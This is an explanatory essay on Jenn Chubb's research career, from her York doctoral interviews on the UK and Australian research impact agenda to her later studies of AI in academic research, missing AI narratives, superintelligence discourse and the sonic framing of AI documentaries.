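# Jenn Chubb's career, from research impact policy to AI narratives and responsible AI

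## Doctoral research at York on the impact agenda, 2011 to 2017

Jenn Chubb is a Senior Lecturer in Sociology at the University of York in England, where she studies how people govern, describe and react to science and technology. Much of her current work concerns artificial intelligence (AI), according to the university's *Jennifer Chubb* page. She studies AI narratives, the stories people tell about AI in fiction, news, marketing, policy and scholarship. She also works on responsible AI, the effort to develop and use AI with regard for those it affects and to decide where not to use it. Her research career began with a different subject. In her doctoral thesis, *Instrumentalism and epistemic responsibility*, Chubb (2017) examined how academics in the UK and Australia were responding to a new demand to show what good their research did outside universities.

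### Predicting benefit and proving it

The impact agenda is the policy of asking academics to predict, and later to prove, the benefit of their research outside universities. In the UK it grew out of the Warry report of 2006, which recommended that the research councils, the public bodies that award research grants, weigh likely benefits when choosing between proposals. The councils introduced "impact plans" in 2007. Critics objected that nobody can forecast what research will lead to, and in 2009 the councils brought in a softer version called Pathways to Impact. This was a two-page statement of who might benefit from a project and what the applicants would do to help them benefit. Applicants who saw no such prospect could explain why, and the councils promised that this would not count against pure research, though a good statement could still give one strong application an advantage over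 another.

Universities later gave evidence of their impact through the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's periodic assessment of university research. For the first REF, in 2014, departments wrote case studies of changes their research had already brought about beyond academia. Expert panels graded each case for its "reach" and "significance". Impact made up 20 per cent of the overall result, which affected how much public money a university received.

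In 2004, the Australian government began planning a scheme to assess research impact through case studies. A new government cancelled it in 2007, and the UK then took up the method. A group of Australian universities ran their own trial with 162 case studies in 2012, and from 2014 the Australian Research Council asked for short impact statements in grant applications.

Many academics were furious. The scientist Donald Braben led a campaign against Pathways to Impact, arguing that discoveries such as Faraday's electromagnetic induction came from creativity and luck, and that the new statements would lead applicants to lie. In *Weighing the Impact Agenda*, an article for general readers, Chubb (2017) recalls that a hearse drew up outside the offices of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). But most of the loudest objectors were male professors of science, and Chubb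 wanted to know whether other academics shared their views.

### An insider's interviews

Chubb took her PhD in Education at York under Paul Wakeling. She had a background in philosophy, an interest she credits partly to Richard Franks of the University of Leeds. From October 2010 to March 2016 she also worked full time at a research-intensive UK university, training and supporting its staff in research and innovation, a job closely related to the impact agenda she was studying.

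Chubb interviewed 51 academics, 30 at that UK university and 21 at one in Australia, neither of which she names. The sample was senior, with 37 professors. Most of the UK interviews took place in the summer of 2011. In July 2013 she travelled to Australia, where she held 19 interviews over nine days, and she later held two more by Skype. In March 2015 she returned to the UK university to interview four women in the physical sciences, because men so outnumbered women in her first round. She interviewed those four women after the first REF and the other UK academics before it, so any difference between them could come from timing as easily as from gender.

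The interviews were semi-structured. Chubb had a list of topics but changed the order and asked follow-up questions. She then used thematic analysis, coding passages of the transcripts and grouping the codes into themes. Some codes, such as "academic freedom" and "duty", came from her questions, while others, such as "ivory tower", came from the transcripts. A passage could have several codes. When an Australian professor of languages said it was "a bit too precious" to call impact an assault on academic freedom, Chubb coded the remark under freedom, responsibility and ivory tower.

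Chubb's job is the obvious difficulty with this design, because some UK interviewees may have known her from training sessions and, as she admits, may have seen her as "the university". She says they might have praised impact out of politeness or worry about their jobs, or complained more loudly in the hope that she would pass the complaint on. Some did use the interview to vent, and one banged the desk. Chubb notes that she told everyone she was acting as a research student and promised anonymity, and that nobody asked to see a transcript or to withdraw. She also says that she kept the same views after leaving the job, which reassured her "to some extent". This is some evidence that the job did not bias her analysis, but she left a year after the last interview, so her unchanged views cannot show what people would have told a stranger.

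The funding raises a separate doubt about the choice of interviewees. The UK interviews were supported by the EPSRC's Pathways to Impact Award, a scheme meant to make impact a normal part of research grants. As a condition of that support, Chubb invited five academics who held such awards, all of them men, from engineering, computer science, electronics, physics and maths. Their university had chosen them because their ideas looked ready for use outside academia. Chubb acknowledges that they were likely to favour the policy. To address this, she obtained a list of more than 500 names from applications to the research councils, including rejected ones, and recruited from it across the disciplines. In Australia, the university's research office proposed the interviewees.

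### Freedom and the duty to the public

Chubb asked her interviewees whether the impact agenda compromised academic freedom, which was its critics' main charge. She also asked whether academics had a duty to communicate their work, as the Royal Society's Bodmer report had said in 1985.

| Answer | UK (30) | Australia (21) | Total (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact compromises academic freedom | 13 | 6 | 19 |
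| It does not | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not sure | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Academics have a duty to communicate | 19 | 11 | 30 |
| They do, with a caveat | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Any other answer | 3 | 1 | 4 |

So the largest group saw no threat to freedom, which is good evidence that the campaigners did not speak for all academics, but not of much more. If all five award holders were among the 15 in the UK who saw no threat, excluding them would leave 10, fewer than the 13 who felt compromised. Chubb herself warns that the numbers are too small to represent academics in general.

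Some interviewees who denied that impact compromised their freedom were still unhappy with the policy. Chubb reports that more than two thirds of the interviewees, at least 35 people, described it with words like "confine", "constrict" and "inhibit". Even if that group included everyone who answered "yes" or "not sure", at least nine of its members must have answered "no".

Interviewees' answers depended a good deal on what they understood by "academic freedom" and "impact". They described academic freedom as freedom to think, to speak out and to work without direction from funders, but many also thought that ethics limited it and that academics should have an academic reason for using it. Those who believed funders wanted predictions of impact tended to feel threatened, while those who believed the policy left room for pure research tended not to. Researchers in applied fields often had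 little academic freedom to begin with. One UK researcher in electronics said she did what she had funding to do and had no time for anything else.

Chubb attributes the larger group's calm to epistemic responsibility, the duties researchers have in producing and sharing knowledge. Many interviewees felt that public money obliged them to account for their work, and some argued forcefully for impact. "Academic freedom is compromised and so it should be!" said a UK professor of education. An agricultural scientist in Australia called research a well-paid indulgence and saw no reason why academics should not have to justify it. A UK lecturer in social policy thought it reasonable for researchers to tell their funders how they spent the money.

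In the table, 47 of the 51 accepted some duty to communicate, which seems to be even stronger support for this view. But agreeing was easy because Chubb's question carried the authority of the Royal Society, and she herself notes that talking to the public is a route to impact, not the same thing as the impact agenda. The caveats were often substantial, with several people saying that the duty fell on universities as a whole, or that nobody trained or rewarded academics for it.

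In a talk the following year, *Freedom and responsibility*, Chubb (2018) said her interviewees seemed to accept any loss of freedom as a "necessary sacrifice". She wrote on one slide that over half of them called academic freedom outmoded, which overstates the finding in her thesis, where she attributes that view to several people within a group of 25. She and Mark Reed, who had commented on the thesis, developed the theme of responsibility in *Epistemic responsibility as an edifying force in academic research* (2017). Their second paper, *The politics of research impact* (2018), covered how academics thought the policy would affect funding, motivation and the quality of research.

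### Knowledge without an evident use

Instrumentalism, the first word of the thesis title, means valuing knowledge for what it produces. Almost all the interviewees defended pure research against it, including many who did applied work. They gave two reasons, which are easy to confuse.

A historian in Australia gave the example of the laser, which began as an interesting property of light that its discoverers had no idea how to use, and later earned fortunes in electronics and medicine. Nobody could have written an honest impact statement for it at the start. This is a strong objection to Pathways to Impact, which asked researchers to state the benefits before the work began, but a weaker one to the 2014 REF, which accepted research going back to 1993. The example defends only research that eventually proves useful. An Australian professor of literature argued instead that the arts and humanities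 pursue knowledge "for its intrinsic value, not for its impact", an objection that allowing more time for impact would not answer.

It is less certain whether the policy pushed anyone away from pure research. Some interviewees said it had, and a UK psychologist admitted doing bad research "because I thought that's what they wanted". Chubb found no evidence in the wider literature that settled the question, and her interviews record what academics believed funders preferred, not what funders chose.

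Status also mattered. A UK sociologist said that one's best work is never the applied work, and an Australian chemical engineer said that her university valued discovery above everything else. Applied scientists there felt that colleagues looked down on them, and the impact agenda offered the prospect of some respect.

These attitudes led Chubb to her largest claim, the "two by two cultures" of research impact. The phrase plays on C. P. Snow's "two cultures", the divide he saw between the arts and the sciences. Chubb instead grouped the pure arts with the pure physical sciences, whose members struggled to connect their work with practical use, and separated them from engineering and the life, earth and social sciences, where use came more naturally. On this subject, a pure mathematician would then have more in common with a philosopher than with an engineer.

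Chubb based the grouping on people's attitudes to impact, not on what they did to achieve it. When she counted the activities that interviewees mentioned, those in the arts and humanities leaned towards public engagement and those in the physical sciences towards commerce, though she places the pure branches of both in the same culture. The numbers are small here too, because she recruited physical scientists, mathematicians and engineers as a single group of 15, which her division then splits. She says herself that the division looks very like the old distinction between pure and applied research. She goes beyond it by suggesting that the impact agenda could raise the standing of applied work and give disciplines on the same side of the division a reason to collaborate.

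### Overselling in grant applications

In 2016, Chubb and Richard Watermeyer, then at the University of Bath, published *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, whose finding about honesty reached the newspapers. They used the term "impact sensationalism" for the way applicants dress up their impact statements to win money. According to the University of York (2016), many interviewees said they would have to embellish the claim where a project had no obvious impact, and they felt that this compromised their integrity. The reaction was much the same in both countries.

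A mathematician in Australia who studies symmetrical networks was happy to write that her work helps people to understand such networks and that symmetry matters a great deal in searching the internet, both of which are true. She said that she could not make the embellished claim that she was building a bigger and better search engine, because nobody was going to apply her work directly to search engines. But the false claim is so close to the true ones that a reviewer from another field might well not notice the difference.

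The UK rules let applicants say that they foresaw no impact, but applicants did not trust the rules. Money was scarce, and a UK computer scientist told Chubb that leaving the section empty would feel like reducing her chances. If that fear was common, the councils' promise to protect pure research did little good, however sincere it was.

All of this evidence is testimony, and Chubb did not compare applications with what the projects later delivered, so the study cannot show how often people exaggerated or whether exaggerating won them grants. But senior academics in two countries did describe the same temptation, in confidence, to someone who worked in the field. Times Higher Education covered the paper, and the Australian Broadcasting Corporation ran an article and a radio feature. Chubb returned to the subject in 2021, in a paper on epistemic corruption written with the philosophers Ian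 James Kidd and Josh Forstenzer.

### Feelings, and who does the "soft" work

*Fear and loathing in the academy?* (2017), written with Watermeyer and Wakeling, examined how academics felt about the impact agenda. Chubb describes academics who felt anxious, demoralised or jealous, and some who feared that public engagement would expose them or damage their credibility with colleagues. A theatre professor worried that the policy taught people to value nothing but money. Others welcomed the policy. A politics lecturer said that applying research to real political problems was "where my heart lies". An archaeology professor, who thought academics "ridiculously privileged", called the effort of finding some outside benefit "a minor tax".

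Chubb had not planned to ask about gender, but it came up in the interviews. Interviewees spoke of "hard" impact, usually economic, and "soft" impact, such as community work and public engagement. Some associated soft impact with women. A few men said that women were better at it, and one said this was because women were less competitive. Some of the women who did this work said that it brought them no credit. One academic in Australia thought it brought negative credit, since community service took time from everything else. A UK computer scientist had won an award for her work but felt that her university did not take it seriously enough to enter it as a REF case study, and she suspected that the university would have treated a man differently. Another woman disagreed and attributed success to being articulate, regardless of sex.

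Chubb treats these remarks as a snapshot and does not claim that the impact agenda caused the attitudes behind them. But the remarks suggest that a seemingly neutral policy could reward men more if universities rank economic impact above social impact and women do more of the social kind. Chubb and Gemma Derrick explored the question further in a 2020 paper, *The impact a-gender*, which also looked at how evaluators judge impact.

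## From research policy to AI at Sheffield and York, 2017 to 2021

After her doctorate, Chubb took a research post at the University of Sheffield, where she studied research assessment and how governments use scientific expertise. The University of York's *Dr Jennifer Chubb* page gives no start date, but the projects it lists from this period are dated 2018 and 2019. She worked on several of them with James Wilsdon, Sheffield's professor of research policy, who had chaired *The Metric Tide*, an independent government review of research metrics.

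### The Real-Time REF Review

In April 2018, Research England, which distributes public research money to English universities, announced a pilot study of what academics thought of the REF. Netta Weinstein, a psychologist at Cardiff University, led the study, with Wilsdon as co-investigator, according to the University of Sheffield's *Pilot study to explore a real time evaluation of the Research Excellence Framework* (2018). The study was meant to track academics' opinions while universities prepared for the 2021 REF, instead of asking them to look back on it.

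Chubb co-wrote *The Real-Time REF Review* (Weinstein, Wilsdon and colleagues, 2019) as the third of four authors. The team surveyed 598 academics at Cardiff, Sheffield, Sussex and Lincoln, and interviewed 21 people who managed the REF at those universities.

On average, the academics were moderately negative about the REF and the managers slightly positive. Extreme hostility was rare, much as Chubb had found with the impact agenda. Academics liked the pressure to make research openly available. They thought the REF did most harm by encouraging universities to game the rules and by discouraging creative work. Overselling came up again, this time in impact case studies. Of the changes planned for 2021, academics were least keen on raising the weight of impact from 20 to 25 per cent.

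Chubb's thesis had left open whether assessment changes what people study. In the survey, 15 per cent of respondents said they had been asked to change the focus of their research to suit the REF. None of the managers felt confident that the REF was having this effect, though some said it might "focus minds". The survey answers are better evidence because they come from the researchers themselves. But they do not show how many complied, and the research team worked at two of the four universities, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. *Understanding perceptions of the Research Excellence Framework among UK researchers* (2022) later extended the pilot to all disciplines.

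### From governing science to the ethics of health AI

At Sheffield, Chubb also joined S4D4C, a European project on science diplomacy, the use of science in relations between countries. She worked on a case study of infectious disease with Ivo Šlosarčík of Charles University and Nadia Meyer of the German Aerospace Center. Šlosarčík, Meyer and Chubb (2019) reported in *Science diplomacy and infectious diseases* that scientists and diplomats found the concept useful but public health managers used it less readily. A longer version about the Zika virus followed in 2020.

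Chubb came closer to AI with *A review of recent evidence on the governance of emerging science and technology* (2018), which she wrote with Wilsdon and three others for the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds health research. One co-author, Jack Stilgoe, had helped to develop a framework for responsible innovation, which means anticipating how a technology might affect people while there is still time to change it. The review is the earliest item on Chubb's York publication list that deals with new technology and not only research policy, though she dates her focus on emerging technologies and AI to her return to York in 2019.

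Her first published AI study combined AI with her earlier subject, research impact. In *Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use in Artificial Intelligence Health Research*, Samuel, Chubb and Derrick (2021) interviewed 18 researchers in the UK and Canada who applied AI to population health, for example to predict disease outbreaks. They wanted to know whether these researchers felt responsible for what happened after publication, including the harms of research as well as the benefits emphasised by the impact agenda.

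The researchers thought about the ethics of their own projects separately from the ethics of AI in society. In their projects, ethics meant keeping data anonymous, storing it safely and respecting the terms of access. They had learned this partly from their universities' ethics committees, which asked about privacy and seldom about the AI. Only two interviewees described a committee requesting information about the software. The researchers' larger worries were about how society would use AI. One asked who would answer for an algorithm that decided which town should get Ebola vaccines. Nearly all of them knew of no rules or regulator for uses outside the clinic.

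Everyone accepted some responsibility for how others applied their work, but several said that the profession gave them little reason to act on it. Funders and journals wanted novelty, and it was harder to get money for checking that a model worked. One researcher said that some colleagues chose journals that did not ask for such checks, and called this "cheating". Another said of taking responsibility, "if it's voluntary then no-one will do it". These are a few remarks from volunteers in one field, but the volunteers were describing the rewards in their own jobs. The paper called for a new body to review how people use such research once it is published.

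### Peter Cowling, Darren Reed and the Digital Creativity Labs

At York, Chubb worked in the Digital Creativity Labs, a research centre funded by two research councils and the government's innovation agency. There she began to work with Peter Cowling, a professor of AI, and Darren Reed, a senior lecturer in sociology at York.

The earliest dated evidence of the collaboration is a public talk that Chubb and Cowling gave at the York Barbican on 8 February 2020. The University of York's *The future of artificial intelligence and humanity* (2020) advertised twenty minutes on what the world might look like in 2050 if people got the very best from AI, "if only we knew what utopia looked like". The announcement listed Cowling at both the Digital Creativity Labs and Queen Mary University of London, so the work with Chubb continued across two universities. Reed first appears with them on a paper that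 the journal *AI & Society* received in March 2021. All three belonged to the Labs, which is the obvious explanation for how they met, but none of them seems to have published an account of their meeting or said whose idea the study was.

### Twenty-five interviews in the first summer of Covid-19

For the study, Chubb, Cowling and Reed put the question from the talk to other academics. They searched recent publications on AI and the future, and mapped the institutes and universities working on the subject. They then emailed people who had published on AI and held a research post. Nobody refused, though several did not reply. The 25 who took part worked in the UK, Europe, Canada and the US. Twelve were in the social sciences and five in the arts and humanities. The other eight were grouped under physical, natural and life sciences, although the fields listed for them are all in computing,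 electrical engineering and robotics.

*Speeding up to keep up* (Chubb, Cowling and Reed, 2021) reports that 16 of the 25 interviewees were women. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022), based on the same interviews, reports that 16 "did not identify as male", which could include people who are not women. Chubb was lead author of both papers.

The team interviewed people online in the summer of 2020 because the pandemic had forced it to change its plans. The ethics approval's reference number ends in 20200323, which looks like the date 23 March 2020, when the UK's first lockdown began. The interviewers offered an informal, off-the-record chat beforehand, since it is hard to put people at ease over video.

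Participants received the interview questions in advance. The first questions were about the stories that people commonly tell about AI, how far these differ from reality and who features in them. Interviewees were then asked to imagine a future with AI at work, at home, in academic life, in games and in culture, and to say how they felt about that future. The last questions were about who should take responsibility for reaching it and what stories to tell. The 2022 paper used the answers about stories, while *Speeding up to keep up* used only what people said about AI in research.

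### What the interviewees wanted from AI

Most of the interviewees wanted help with narrow, tedious jobs, such as searching the literature, summarising papers, formatting references and finding their way around archives. One was months into a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones, and still had no good way to narrow down the papers. Another, who could not afford a research assistant, said, "AI come here and do your magic". A few mentioned tools that people easily forget are AI, such as web search and the blurred background on a video call. One went further and said that some fields were "genuinely amenable to just machine discovery of new theories".

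Participants also hoped that AI would link disciplines, by introducing researchers to colleagues they would never otherwise meet, and would help them reach the public. Chubb and colleagues say that participants "overwhelmingly" saw this potential. The evidence they print is weaker than that word suggests, because three of the five quotations on interdisciplinary work carry the same interviewee's label. The labels are also unreliable. Each number should identify one person, but number 12 appears variously as a psychologist, a social scientist and a scholar in the arts and humanities, and one remark appears twice under different fields. This makes it hard to tell how many people held a given view.

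Some of the fears concerned skill. One interviewee described the work of Ewa Luger, who studies AI in accounting and argues that accountants learn their trade partly through dull tasks such as going through receipts. If software takes over those tasks, the next generation may never develop the judgement that comes from doing them. The same could happen to a doctoral student who never has to read through a hundred abstracts. Another interviewee, who enjoyed sifting the literature, suspected that a machine able to do it would go on to take over more of the work, putting them "out of a big passion" as well as a job.

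Interviewees were fairly confident that established academics would keep their posts. They were more worried about early-career researchers and the humanities, where one interviewee had already seen universities hiring fewer people. The same person suspected that managers short of money would use programs that "don't fully work" to justify cutting staff. An interviewee in the arts and humanities feared that automated student admissions would overlook unusual applicants, because a system trained on past decisions favours people who resemble those admitted before.

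Chubb had spent much of her time at Sheffield on research evaluation, but no interviewee mentioned using AI for it, and most did not bring up peer review either. Funders were already trying it, with the Research Council of Norway using machine learning to manage grants and China's main science funder using AI to choose reviewers. Yet the paper concludes that forms of evaluation requiring "emotional and nuanced judgement" should avoid AI, and says that participants thought it undesirable to replace human judgement in peer review. One participant said so clearly, but the rest of the case comes from the authors and from interviewees' general preference for AI that assists people. The recommendation may be sensible, but the interviews give it little support.

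### Saving time under output targets

The main argument of *Speeding up to keep up* is about what happens to the time that AI saves. The argument starts with the UK government's plan to raise spending on research and development to 2.4 per cent of national income by 2027. The government expected measurable results in return, through the REF and the conditions attached to grants, and universities pass those expectations on to their staff.

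Suppose AI saves a researcher one day a week of searching and summarising. If the university rewards the number of papers and grants, it is prudent to spend that day writing another paper. Colleagues with the same tools do the same, so everyone has more to read and needs more AI to get through it. Scores go up, but nothing in this process makes the papers better. Chubb and colleagues think quality may even fall, because people in a hurry have less time for the judgement that leads to unexpected interpretations.

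The danger comes from the targets, and AI makes it worse. With different rewards, researchers could spend the same free day on a harder problem or a more careful experiment. Chubb, Reed and Cowling therefore want universities and funders to reconsider what they measure before they buy tools to speed it up, and they point to earlier campaigns for the responsible use of metrics as a model. In "Booster or treadmill?", a shorter version for the magazine *Research Europe*, they complained that the UK's National AI Strategy had plenty on productivity but little on whether AI would make life any better.

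Much of this comes from Chubb's earlier work. The paper cites her 2017 article in *The Conversation* for the claim that assessment draws attention to whatever is easy to track and away from what is valuable. It also cites *Artifice or integrity*, her study with Watermeyer of overselling in grant applications, when it warns of harm to academics' sense of who they are. The paper could have taken the parallel with that study further. Applicants who embellished their impact statements were responding to what they thought funders rewarded, and a tool that writes more fluently would have made this easier. Wilsdon, whom the authors thank for critical comments, had made a similar comparison between AI and metrics at a workshop in January 2021.

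The interviews support some steps of the argument better than others. Several people said that AI saved them time, and many said that research was growing too fast to follow. "We shouldn't be doing that", one said of the explosion in publishing. But the study did not measure how researchers used the time they saved, and some interviewees expected to spend it on basic research or on talking to the public. That expectation contradicts the argument unless the targets prevent them from doing so, which the study did not test. The health researchers' complaints about novelty and validation are more direct evidence that rewards can displace careful work, though the study did not measure the effects of that pressure either.

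The findings also call for caution because the interviewees were twenty-five specialists in AI and its future, who cannot represent academics in general, most of whom had given the subject far less thought in 2020. Lockdown may have made people more willing to welcome technology, or more tired of it. Chubb and her co-authors acknowledge that their prompts asked about opportunities and that interviewees answered accordingly, which makes the worries more telling than the enthusiasm. The paper's definition of AI covers problems that can be stated as data inputs and outputs and excludes the creation of meaning, so the conclusion that interpretation should stay with humans is partly built into the definition.

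## Missing AI narratives and the XR Stories fellowship, from 2020

In the 2020 interviews, Chubb, Reed and Cowling also asked which stories about AI were missing. They reported the answers in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, which appeared online in 2022 and in a journal issue in 2024. By then Chubb had a fellowship at XR Stories, the York-based research programme on storytelling and new media, where she later studied the sounds and pictures that accompany stories about AI.

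### Stories and sociotechnical imaginaries

The paper builds on the work of Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal at the University of Cambridge, who study how fiction and the media portray intelligent machines. In *AI Narratives* (2020), which they edited with Sarah Dillon, they argued that these stories matter because they form the background against which people develop real AI systems.

Chubb and her co-authors took their framework from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society. Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim defined sociotechnical imaginaries as shared visions of a desirable future that depend on science and technology, and that institutions sustain and act out in public. In a national AI strategy, for example, a government describes the country it hopes AI will help create. Cave and Dihal wanted researchers to pay more attention to the role of stories in such visions, and Chubb and her colleagues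 asked which visions were missing.

### Common stories and missing ones

Interviewees described two kinds of positive story. One is too optimistic and presents AI as the answer to problems such as climate change, while the other treats AI as a sort of magic. The negative stories were about AI overtaking humanity or threatening a person's safety or livelihood. All the interviewees thought this polarisation was unhelpful, and most blamed the media, science fiction writers or technology companies.

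The interviewees said the public heard most about surveillance, robots, job losses, big technology companies and superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence). Their most common example was *The Terminator*. One interviewee thought Hollywood had only two plots about AI: the machine wants to become human, like Pinocchio, or it rebels. This person suggested replacing the word "AI" with "software" to see whether a story still made sense. Another wondered how people would feel about AI if their first story about it had been *WALL-E*, in which a robot cleans up after humanity.

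Most of the missing stories were less dramatic. One interviewee talked about factories, farms and postal processing, which few storytellers cover although AI already brings small benefits there. Others wanted to hear about AI as a tool for musicians, about X-rays that reveal tumours, or about technology that helps communities redesign public services. One pointed out that facial recognition could intensify policing of the communities the police already stop and search most. Another, who could not drive because of poor eyesight, longed for self-driving cars, though their partner hated the idea.

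These findings are the interviewees' opinions about stories. Chubb and colleagues say they did not study the stories themselves, so they cannot show that stories about farms are rarer than stories about killer robots. They also did not ask members of the public what they had heard or believed. Their abstract says the findings "indicate that dominant narratives distract and mislead" the public, but interviews with 25 specialists cannot establish that.

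"Missing" is also a loose description of the themes. Chubb and her co-authors admit that stories about AI and creativity already exist, yet they put creativity first among their areas for new ones. Their questions may explain why, since the three leading themes (creativity, science and education, and everyday life) closely match the settings in which they had asked people to imagine AI. The unreliable labels also make one person's point look like several people's, because parts of the remark about factories and farms appear under three different labels.

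### The "story crisis" and three questions

The phrase "AI story crisis" in the paper's subtitle came from one interviewee, who spoke of "a little bit of a 'story crisis' in the world these days" in a sentence that did not mention AI. The authors applied the phrase to AI, added a question mark and conceded that "crisis" might be the wrong word for something "chronic and stable". Chubb used the phrase more freely in a public lecture at York. According to XR Stories' *The Artificial Intelligence story crisis* (2022), she called for a wider range of storytellers.

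Chubb and her colleagues advise asking who is telling a story, in what genre and for what purpose. These questions could be applied to a 2022 news story about Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA, the company's conversational AI, was sentient. In a summary of their research for XR Stories, Chubb and her colleagues quote him comparing LaMDA to a child of seven or eight who happens to know physics.

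Lemoine, a Google employee with inside knowledge, told the story first, and news organisations then retold it. The genre was news, but Chubb and Çetin (2022) point out in *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* that many outlets borrowed from science fiction by illustrating the story with the Terminator. Lemoine seems to have wanted to convince people that he was right, while the outlets also wanted readers. These motives help to explain why the story spread, but the story does not fit the paper's picture of technology companies promoting their products, since Google rejected Lemoine's claim.

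The three questions cannot settle whether LaMDA was sentient, because someone with a stake in a story may still be telling the truth. Chubb based her own answer on other evidence, noting that most academics and AI practitioners thought LaMDA was imitating what people had already written online.

### Why some stories might be missing

Chubb, Reed and Cowling offer two explanations of their own. The first is that AI is at an early stage. New technologies often provoke extreme reactions, as when the penny-farthing bicycle became a symbol of aggressive, danger-seeking masculinity and electricity inspired talk of spirits. More ordinary stories replace the extreme ones once people get used to a technology. The second is that powerful people crowd out stories from those with less power, in which case the missing stories may appear only after a struggle, or never.

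The authors suggest combining the two explanations, with moments of political criticism helping a technology become ordinary. That is plausible, but it makes the explanations harder to test. If everyday stories were missing only because AI was new, all kinds of them should have multiplied as more people used it. If exclusion matters more, there should now be many stories about office workers and students using AI, but still few by or about people it harms. The interviews cannot show which is happening, but comparing news coverage from 2020 and 2026 could help.

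The authors also want scrutiny, regulation and ethics to make it harder for people to shape the dominant stories they profit from. They do not say what the regulation would involve. A rule against false advertising would be fairly easy to defend, but one limiting which visions of the future a company may promote would restrict legitimate argument.

### Does superintelligence distract from present harm?

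Many interviewees thought that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from more pressing problems. One said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, made the subject easy to discuss but did not make it the greatest risk. This complaint became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

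The stories about catastrophe strengthened people's belief that AI could cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The third, larger experiment showed no such drop. Participants in all the groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

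This is good evidence against the idea that people who worry about extinction stop worrying about bias, but weaker evidence against the interviewees' broader complaint. The experiments measured opinions after a few headlines, not after years of coverage. Newspapers also have limited space and parliaments limited time, so superintelligence could displace other subjects there without changing what readers say in a survey.

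The interviewees' complaint also depended on how likely they thought superintelligence was. Chubb and colleagues say that the interviewees disagreed about this, but elsewhere that almost all of them considered the idea better suited to fiction. One called human-level AI "more of a question for science fiction than anything we can realistically expect". Another said the idea that AI could replace people was "absolute nonsense", because it could do only narrow tasks. Chubb seems to have had similar doubts. When the University of York announced an October 2022 seminar on her documentary research, it referred to hopes and fears about a future with AI "which may never come".

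Other specialists took the prospect more seriously. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers, published in 2018, whose median respondent gave a 5 per cent probability that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as human extinction. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

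An account of AI that treats superintelligence as fiction leaves out a danger that leading people in the field take seriously, even though their warnings are not forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Many interviewees wanted people to learn forecasting so that they would think more rigorously about the future. That would be a better way to judge superintelligence than calling it fiction.

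Present harms remain urgent whether human-level AI arrives soon, late or never. For example, people need help if facial recognition leads the police to stop them wrongly. The interviewees' case for telling stories about such harms therefore does not depend on how likely superintelligence is, though their case for dismissing superintelligence does. Gilardi drew a similar conclusion in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

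### The sound of AI documentaries

Chubb began her fellowship at XR Stories in 2020 and moved from studying the content of AI stories to studying their soundtracks. She called the project "AI, what's that sound?" and worked on its early stages with Liam Maloney, who studies music. She studied sonic framing, the way music and sound design shape how an audience understands a subject. A well-known example is the two-note theme from *Jaws*, which made many viewers afraid of sharks. She was most interested in documentaries because viewers tend to take them as fact. In XR Stories' *AI, What's that Sound?*, she said music can make an audience "take sides on a narrative that is notionally objective".

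In *Establishing counterpoints in the sonic framing of AI narratives* (2023), Chubb and David Beer, a sociologist at York, examined ten documentaries, including *Coded Bias*, *The Social Dilemma*, *AlphaGo* and the BBC's *Hyper Evolution*. They noted the sounds that accompanied robots, brains and moods such as fear, and interviewed five directors, composers and sound designers. They did not link quotations to films, to protect the interviewees' anonymity.

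Chubb and Beer organised the results using counterpoint, a musical technique in which two or more independent melodies sound together. They treated the human and the machine as two such melodies. The eighteenth-century theorist Johann Fux described five types of counterpoint, which they reduced to four.

| Type | What the soundtrack does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matching voices | Gives human and machine separate sounds of similar weight | A flat, glitching voice accompanies pictures of a robot |
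| Dominant line | Brings one side to the front | Rising strings and a distorted cello accompany robots in a factory |
| Offset | Sets several contrasting sounds against one | Gentle strings for Erica, a humanlike robot, give way to a pounding synthesiser |
| Pronounced mixing | Blends the two so that the boundary is hard to hear | Insect noises represent neurons in the brain |

The interviews are the more revealing part of the study. One film-maker freely called sound design "manipulative" and said this was a reason to use it responsibly. Another recalled a long discussion about how dark the soundtrack should be, prompted by worry that the film was "getting too gloomy". The designer who used insects to represent neurons wanted to make organic sounds from electronic sources and electronic sounds from organic ones. These interviewees knew they were influencing the audience's feelings about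 AI, and some were trying to avoid a simple contrast between warm humans and cold machines.

Chubb and Beer recommend that AI should "sound contrapuntal", so that a soundtrack reflects how closely people and machines now live together. They say they use counterpoint as a metaphor and not to analyse the scores. Their four types overlap, which would be a problem in such an analysis. For example, a low drone appears in their examples of three of the types. They do not report asking anyone else to classify the same scenes, so it is uncertain whether two listeners would agree.

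They also noticed that independent films tended to treat AI with more nuance than big-budget productions, such as those on Netflix. They compared five independent films with two from Netflix, and they rightly leave the question to future research.

The larger gap is that the article draws only on the five professionals, although XR Stories says that Chubb also interviewed members of the public about the effect of the music. The article therefore shows what film-makers intended and what two sociologists heard, but not what viewers came to believe. Chubb and Beer acknowledge that earlier studies disagree about how much background music changes people's views. Researchers could test this fairly simply by showing different groups the same scene about AI with different music and asking what they thought of it.

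### Music-making, children's voice assistants and pictures of robots

Chubb later surveyed musicians and gig-goers in the UK about AI in music, receiving 75 responses, according to the University of York. Respondents were fairly relaxed about AI as long as musicians were open about using it and it worked alongside people. They resisted the idea that AI could imitate feeling or replace a human performer. Chubb presented the musicians' views in a talk titled "From AI to Eternity" at a sociology conference in Porto in August 2024. The project also led to a public exhibition in York.

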